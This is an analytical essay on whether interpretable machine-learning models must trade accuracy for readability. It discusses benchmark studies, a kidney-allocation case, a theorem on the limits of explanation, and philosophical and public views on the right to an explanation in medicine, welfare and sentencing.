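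The result also doesn't show that the models are equally good. Two standard errors either side of 0.6 gives a range from about −0.9 to 2.1 points, and for a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, a two-point gap would mean 2,000 extra mistakes. The bank would need nearly 7,000 test cases to detect a true gap of 0.6 points. A report that a readable model was "not significantly worse" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of test cases.

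### Comparisons across many datasets

Sofie Goethals, David Martens and their colleagues compared readable models with black boxes on nearly 100 standard classification datasets, covering subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a summary by some of the researchers in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that a readable model could replace the black box with no loss of accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. The readable model was less accurate on the rest, but the summary doesn't report by how much. It also describes an earlier model of loan defaults that an average bank customer could understand and that was just under 1% less accurate than the equivalent black box.

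Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, which add up a curve for each input, with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between readability and accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls this strong evidence but notes that the study left out other kinds of readable model.

Researchers cite a 2022 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues on both sides of the debate over whether readable models are less accurate. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) lists it among works that accept the trade-off in theory but rarely observe it in practice. Li cites it for the claim that readable models typically lose a lot of performance. That claim is hard to reconcile with the study itself, in which Bell's team examined two public-policy problems and observed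 no direct trade-off. The team also measured explainability by testing people, and found that they could understand black boxes about as well as supposedly readable models. If that is right, a bank could accept a less accurate model because it seems readable and find that its staff understand it no better.

The study with the most data, the 2026 benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. It shows how much the choice of readable method matters, but not whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones, because it compared the readable methods only with one another. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models and ordinary decision trees were in the bottom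 group. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

Someone who compares a black box only with linear regression may therefore blame readability for a loss of accuracy that comes from choosing a poor readable model. Symbolic regression also showed a small trade-off between readability and accuracy in the benchmark. It did relatively worse on larger datasets, and the researchers think this is probably because its selection rule favoured short formulas too strongly.

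### A measured gap in kidney allocation

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the black box did better. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from dead donors never reach a patient. The organisations responsible offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can skip patients to place a difficult kidney quickly, but this is unfair to those patients.

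The researchers' models predict the probability p that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order carries a penalty of 1, because it may go to waste, while breaking the order unnecessarily carries a penalty of 0.5. The average penalty is therefore 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for breaking it, so breaking it is better when p is below 2/3.

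The readable system has two parts, a decision tree and a set of 80 if-then rules taken from a random forest. Each part makes a recommendation only if its 99% confidence interval for p lies entirely on one side of 2/3. If only one part makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If neither does, or if the two recommendations differ, the system refers the kidney to an expert. In this study, the black-box method XGBoost, which combines many trees, stood in for the expert. The table compares the average cost of the readable system with that of using XGBoost for every case.

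| Who decides in the readable system | Share of 21,574 test kidneys | XGBoost alone | Readable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rules agree | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Rules only | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| XGBoost, after a referral | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

Overall, the readable system's decisions cost 9.1% more. It was right on 80.2% of kidneys, against 81.5% for XGBoost. The test was so large that chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The gap's standard error would have been only about 0.4 points even if the two systems had never been wrong about the same kidney.

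The 9.1% figure also understates the gap, because XGBoost made 6.5% of the readable system's decisions. On the kidneys that the tree and rules handled without XGBoost, the gap is about 10%. About two-thirds of it came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the rules made a recommendation. These kidneys were often of middling quality and were difficult for XGBoost too.

The gap could affect patients. Of the 2,738 better-quality kidneys in the test set that had gone to waste, XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the readable system 1,920, or 159 fewer. Flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept it. The readable system was still clearly more accurate than the standard index of kidney quality, which got about 74% of cases right.

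These figures measure how closely a model matches past decisions. If surgeons had been too cautious about some kidneys, a model that copied them more closely would score higher but give worse advice. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could have an AI agent compare 113 of them with medical research, and it suggested reversing eight. One of the eight sends some kidneys out of order because the donor's creatinine was high, which is a sign of kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that injured kidneys do not necessarily fail sooner after a transplant. The researchers present this work as a proof of concept that needs a fuller clinical review. If doctors confirm the suggestions, the readable rules will have helped reveal mistakes that were scored as correct predictions.

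### Images, language and pretrained models for tables

The case for simple models is weakest for data such as images and sound, where a single pixel or moment means little on its own. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently have the advantage on such data, but argue that developers can make these networks interpretable without losing accuracy, and cite several methods for images. As with concept bottleneck models, however, people can then follow only part of the calculation. For example, they might see that a network recognised a bird by comparing its beak with one in a training picture, but not how it calculated that the beaks were alike.

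According to INSEAD Knowledge, a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for applications such as face recognition, medical diagnosis from images, and generative tools like ChatGPT. Nobody has built a readable model that can draft a letter or answer general questions as well as a large language model. Making a yes-or-no decision about a text is easier, and a readable model that counts words is sometimes good enough.

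Black boxes may also be pulling ahead on tables. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial datasets. Given a bank's table of past loans, it predicts the outcome of new ones with no separate training for that bank. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that one such model, TabPFN, outperformed well-tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. This matters for Rudin's first premise, that most algorithms perform about equally well on tables. However, the study mainly compared TabPFN with other black boxes, so it doesn't show how far behind a good additive model would have been.

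### The time it takes

Readable models can take more computing time even when they are no less accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls the extra computing an "interpretability tax". GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree, took roughly 100 times as long as ordinary tree-building. Its trees were much smaller and almost as accurate. More flexible methods, including explainable boosting machines, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as simple ones. But the benchmark limited each model's final training run to five minutes on one processor core, which is no burden for a bank that retrains its model once a month.

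Staff time is probably the larger expense. Rudin and colleagues note that developers may not know at first what would make a model readable for its users, and may need to consult experts several times to find out. Developers of readable models also invariably discover faults in their data, like the normal heart rates recorded as 0 in the pneumonia study. Fixing these faults delays the launch but improves the model.

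Rudin and her co-authors therefore argue that interpretability often raises accuracy in practice. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this gain because they compare algorithms on data that nobody is allowed to correct. The argument is plausible, but it rests on individual cases. A proper test would give two teams the same messy data, have one build a readable model and the other a black box, and compare the models' accuracy on new cases.

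### Simple explanations of complicated models

A company that keeps its black box still has to decide how much its explanations can leave out. Li argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, and proves that a change in the mix of cases can expose the error. The bank's one-line explanation is wrong only for applicants with a steady income, high debt and a short history, so it is right for 87.5% of applicants if all eight kinds are equally common. If that group made up half of all applicants, the explanation would be right for only 50%, even with the bank's policy unchanged.

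Some models are more complicated than they need to be, so a simpler explanation can match them exactly. The bank's scorecard, for example, is simpler than the original formula but produces the same decision for every applicant. The claim that simpler explanations must be wrong somewhere is true only for models that have no simpler equivalent.

The COMPAS case shows how an approximate explanation can mislead people. According to Rudin and colleagues, ProPublica approximated the secret COMPAS score with a model in which race was important, and wrongly concluded that race was important in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues claim only that the approximation couldn't establish racial bias in COMPAS, not that COMPAS is free of it.

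Equally accurate black boxes can also lead to different explanations. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a simple linear formula, trained several kinds of black box on them, and used SHAP to measure how important each input was. In the true formula, credit utilisation, the share of available credit a person uses, was slightly more important than missed payments, but SHAP ranked them the other way round for two of the five models. Ordinary linear regression would have recovered the formula, so in this example the black boxes made the explanation worse without being more accurate.

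Li also claims that explanations can make predictions more accurate. In the proposed system, one language-model agent writes explanations, a second uses them to predict, and a third revises the instructions. The system outperformed other methods on three tasks, including predicting which customers would leave a company. This result comes from a single-author preprint. Li counts an explanation as faithful if it matches patterns in the data rather than what the model computes, so better predictions would not show that the explanations describe the model correctly.

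### A proof that something has to give

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI system performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They leave "interpretable" undefined, assuming only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, since nobody can read and remember an enormous one.

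For any input x and correct output y, the result in slightly simplified notation is

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI system gives to the correct output. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is zero bits if the system is certain of the correct output, and one bit if it gives it a probability of one half.
- ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits.
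- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang use its average to measure how complex the environment is.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI system, the input or the output.

The proof relies on the fact that someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every output, so they need only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to identify the correct one. The explanation and those bits together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program, once the logarithmic term is added for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

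Suppose the shortest program for a long and intricate output is a million bits long, and the system's performance accounts for 200,000 of them. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs about 800,000 bits. At seven bits per character, explaining how the system responds to a single input takes around 114,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words.

The theorem barely constrains the explanation of a loan decision. The output is "approve" or "refuse", and a program of a few bits can print either word. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore at most a small constant, which sets no meaningful minimum length for the explanation. The same is true of predicting whether a pneumonia patient will die. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a readable model to lose accuracy on a particular table of patients or borrowers.

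Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the theorem covers only complete faithfulness, so even a language model could have an explanation that is nearly faithful, or entirely correct about one aspect of the model. They also see little hope of calculating an environment's complexity in practice. They hypothesize that human language is complex enough for the limit to matter, and support this by noting that nobody generated text well until models became very large.

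They conclude that governments should assume, when they write rules for AI, that explanations will always be incomplete. This is sensible for chatbots and image generators, but a lender can't use the theorem to excuse a vague explanation of a yes-or-no decision.

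## When accuracy should count for more than explanation

Some accuracy gaps are real, as in the kidney study. An organisation that finds one has to decide whether understandable decisions are worth the extra mistakes.

### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London wrote in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that clinicians routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods, which often do better. A year later he argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. His argument runs as follows:

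1. People expect experts to explain their decisions because some experts can. Structural engineers know how loads and materials behave, so they can explain why a bridge will stand.
2. Medical knowledge is rarely that complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.
3. Plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, in the belief that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the belief was false.
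4. Careful testing is therefore better evidence that a treatment works than a theory of how it works, and the same goes for a diagnostic model.
5. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Preferring simple models across the board, without evidence of some benefit that makes up for this, is a "lethal prejudice".

London doesn't think a good score is enough reason to use a model. He wants developers to test a model on several datasets and then compare it with existing care in trials that follow patients forward in time. He also thinks regulators should allow it only for the specific tasks on which it has passed these tests, and hospitals should keep checking it.

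Without these conditions, the comparison with drugs is weaker. A randomised trial shows that a drug causes an improvement, whereas a test on old records shows only that a model predicts those records. A pill also contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local habits, such as which tests doctors order and how staff enter the results.

London also reinterprets the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. He argues that it correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. He is right, but testing the model on past records would not have exposed this mistake, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A readable rule exposed the problem before anyone was hurt, whereas a trial that used the model to admit patients might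 have exposed it through deaths.

### False reassurance and double standards

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give doctors false reassurance about individual decisions. A heat map shows which part of a scan affected the output, but not what the model detected there. Doctors tend to assume that the model detected whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi's team thought thorough validation was a better safeguard. Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, later added that a good heat map of a mammogram highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found, which doesn't help them decide whether to do a biopsy. They also cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

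This is an argument against adding explanations to an opaque model, but it gives no reason to choose an opaque model over a readable one. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who similarly note that the opaque function still makes the decisions after an explanation is added. A hospital therefore should not reject a readable model because heat maps mislead people.

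John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect the brain processes behind a judge's decision, and the reasons people give for their choices can be wrong. Afroogh and colleagues mention people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the real cause was their handedness. Society accepts such everyday reasons from officials, so Zerilli's team did not think it was justified to demand a full account of an algorithm's inner workings.

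A complete account of a decision is too much to ask, but there are grounds for treating machines differently from people. Fifty loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant refused by one may succeed with another, whereas a single model repeats the same mistake on everyone. Officials can also be cross-examined and disciplined. If the reasons people give are unreliable, one response is to check their decisions more closely rather than ask less of machines.

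### What a test score leaves out

A test shows how well a model works only under conditions like those tested. Afroogh and colleagues describe models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that detected patterns in hospital workflow rather than signs of the disease. Such a model could predict well until a hospital reorganised its wards. Hospitals should keep testing, as London would reply, but some patients will be harmed before staff can see a problem in the results.

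An accuracy score also doesn't show which predictions are wrong. If a model is right on 95 patients out of 100, the doctor still has to find the other five. This is a good reason to give doctors some information about each case, but it could be a confidence score instead of an explanation. In the experiments on reviewers, explanations usually added little to a confidence score.

Doctors must also be willing to use the model. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a reply to the charge of lethal prejudice, argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. Accuracy doesn't guarantee use. Afroogh and colleagues cite Kuro, a system that was 90% accurate but achieved only 10% user engagement. They blame neglected social factors, so a better explanation might not have increased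 engagement.

### Reasons for planning and contesting

The moral case for explanation doesn't depend on catching errors. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns what crime he is accused of. He can't prove his innocence, and he couldn't have avoided arrest by obeying a rule he didn't know. Vredenburgh says he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and contest mistakes or unfairness.

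She argues that this ability is important enough to justify a right to explanation wherever people can't realistically avoid an institution's power, as with courts, benefits offices and some private organisations. For explanation to be a right, it must also protect people better than the alternatives, and its drawbacks must be tolerable.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to question whether it is enough to give people evidence of possible unfairness and let them complain. Employers rejected Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, for a series of low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, so they would need to know why the employer thought the test relevant before they could tell whether they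 had been wronged.

To keep costs down, Vredenburgh asks institutions to explain their rules in general terms and to provide free experts, such as caseworkers, who can help people use them. She would even let an institution make decisions with a complex algorithm and explain them with simpler rules that are approximately true. This is the weakest part of her argument, because an approximate rule is wrong for some people, who may base their plans on it for years. She limits this risk by ruling out opaque procedures when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, and people have no chance to learn how to comply. When an institution distributes scarce benefits such as jobs, she allows vaguer explanations as long as all competitors are equally well informed.

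Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. According to a summary by MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they accept that explanations can serve important purposes but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their doubts are most convincing where something else would help more than an explanation. Vredenburgh concedes part of this, writing that explaining a refusal is useless without an appeals process, and that opening more routes to a scarce good is sometimes better than advising people how to compete for it.

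### A scan, a benefit and a sentence

For a cancer scan, accuracy should usually come first. The patient and the doctor both want to know whether there is a tumour, and a biopsy can often confirm or rule out cancer. Knowing the model's rule is of little use to patients, because following it can't change whether they have cancer. If an opaque model finds cancers that a readable one misses on the hospital's own scanners and patients, choosing the readable one is hard to defend. Patients still need reasons when they choose a treatment, but a doctor can give most of those without explaining how the model read the scan.

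A refused benefit is different because the law sets the conditions. An official who can't say which condition a claimant failed to meet hasn't shown that the refusal is correct. Claimants also have information that the office lacks. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

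Australia's system for detecting welfare debts shows that even a general explanation can make decisions more accurate. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months and then nothing for six months, it would assign them $500 for every fortnight, including those in which they had no income and properly claimed benefits. It could then demand money they didn't owe. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of their own calculation.

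Accuracy can't be the only standard for a prison sentence, because a prediction that someone will reoffend doesn't settle how much punishment they deserve. The three-line rule that matched the COMPAS score predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, and people can't change their age. Vredenburgh notes that punishment is commonly thought legitimate only if people could have avoided it by obeying the rules. MINT summarises a related argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar that people must be able to know and challenge how those in power govern them. Accuracy is also harder to measure here, because a court that imprisons someone never finds out what they would have done if free.

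If an opaque score is more accurate than the alternatives, keeping it out of sentencing may send harmless people to prison. But a defendant who can't learn why a court judged him dangerous has no way to show that he is harmless.

### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

A doctor or official often has the final say, so it isn't enough to compare the models alone. In this invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 cases with the help of either model:

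| | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 100 | 80 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 25 | 4 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns | 10 | 0 |
| Errors that remain | 85 | 76 |

The reviewer finds many more errors when the model is readable, but the opaque model still ends with fewer errors, 76 against 85. Ten of those 85 are correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reversed. Without them, the readable model would have had 75 errors, one fewer than the opaque model. A study that counted only corrected errors would leave out these reversals and recommend the wrong system.

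The number of errors left after review is E − c + w, where E is the number of errors the model makes, c is the number the reviewer corrects and w is the number of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly reverses. The reviewer removes a net 15 errors from the readable model and 4 from the opaque one, but that difference of 11 doesn't make up for the readable model's 20 extra errors. The result also depends on the reviewer never wrongly overturning the opaque model. Ten such reversals would leave the opaque model with 86 errors, one more than the readable model.

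The reviewer wrongly overturns only 10 of 900 correct outputs, or 1.1%, but these reversals cancel 40% of the corrections because correct outputs outnumber errors by nine to one. If the readable model improved until it made only 20 errors, and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, the reviewer would correct 5 errors and wrongly overturn about 11 correct outputs, leaving 26 errors. The hospital would then make fewer mistakes without the reviewer, so the review would be worthwhile only if the corrected errors were much more serious than the new ones.

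### What the public prefers

People say they want AI they can understand, but many would give up that understanding for accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated how important it was to be able to understand an AI system in various uses. The averages were 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important". Both groups rated high-stakes uses about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones. In an earlier study of 170 Americans, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures.

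Those questions didn't force participants to choose between interpretability and accuracy. When later studies did, participants put accuracy first, particularly when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce, the same conditions that had made them value interpretability more. Because high stakes make people want both, the importance of a decision can't determine which to prioritize. Hamilton Mann nevertheless advises leaders in the Stanford Social Innovation Review to put explainability first wherever a wrong decision could do serious harm, as in healthcare or law, even if performance suffers.

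British citizens' juries, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before voting, reached a different view of when accuracy should come first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports on two juries of 18 people that each met for five days. Jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explainability as much as accuracy, or more. They thought explanations would give people more opportunity to learn and improve their prospects, and would help staff find and fix bias in a system. These reasons are close to Vredenburgh's. However, 36 people are too few to show what the whole country would think after the same discussion.

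People's choices may also differ from their stated views when an explanation is optional. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of newer research, points out that decision-makers can now buy a cheap, accurate prediction and skip the explanation. That way, a lender could avoid learning whether race or sex affected its decisions. Surveys of the public don't measure that temptation, and they can't determine what an institution owes the minority for whom an accurate system's predictions are wrong.

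### Certifying systems instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to test and certify AI systems. This would replace post-hoc explanations for the people who use AI or are subject to it. Panels would set the standards, certificates would record how each system performed under controlled conditions, and audits would continue after its release. The public would rely on these experts much as patients rely on a pharmacist. Afroogh and colleagues compare such systems to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

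The proposal allows for research into how models work, and Afroogh and colleagues write that simple, understandable models could be preferable when they perform adequately.

Their best argument is against the compromise of having experts check the explanations. If an explanation differs from what the model computes, an expert's approval makes a false account more persuasive, which they call "expert-endorsed misinformation". They also argue that any incomplete explanation needs a further explanation of how it relates to the model, and so on without end. This second argument is less convincing, because a developer can test a particular claim about a model by changing the input and running it again.

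*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers that even an approximate explanation can improve doctors' working understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy is easy to test for a given product, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that it is true of some explanations and false of many. The claim about justification is more worrying, since a doctor could sincerely defend a decision with an account that misdescribes the model. A certifier could address both claims by testing the model, its explanations and typical reviewers together, as in the example of 1,000 cases, and keeping only the explanations that reduce the number of remaining errors.

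"Verification" can also mean checking every output or certifying a system in advance. Checking every output takes much expert time and reintroduces reviewers' mistakes. Certification avoids these problems but covers only average performance, so a claimant can't learn from it which document is missing. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that relying on experts could create bottlenecks, introduce the biases of their professions and give powerful interests control over who gets approved. Their discussion of limitations doesn't cover how to certify a system that keeps changing.

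Paracetamol stays the same after approval, but developers update AI models often. To measure an error rate of about 8% to within one percentage point, a certifier needs roughly 3,000 cases with known outcomes. A hospital that sees 250 such cases a month would take a year to collect them. If the supplier updates the model monthly, the certificate would cover a mix of 12 versions, most of them already replaced. Testing each version on stored cases is much faster, but it works only while those cases resemble current ones.

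Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a plan that sets out which updates the maker may release and how it must test them. This suits small, predictable updates, such as retraining on more scans from the same type of machine. Such a plan is much harder to write for a chatbot whose supplier replaces the whole underlying model. A hospital could insist on keeping the certified version, but that version's known faults would remain until the next one was certified.
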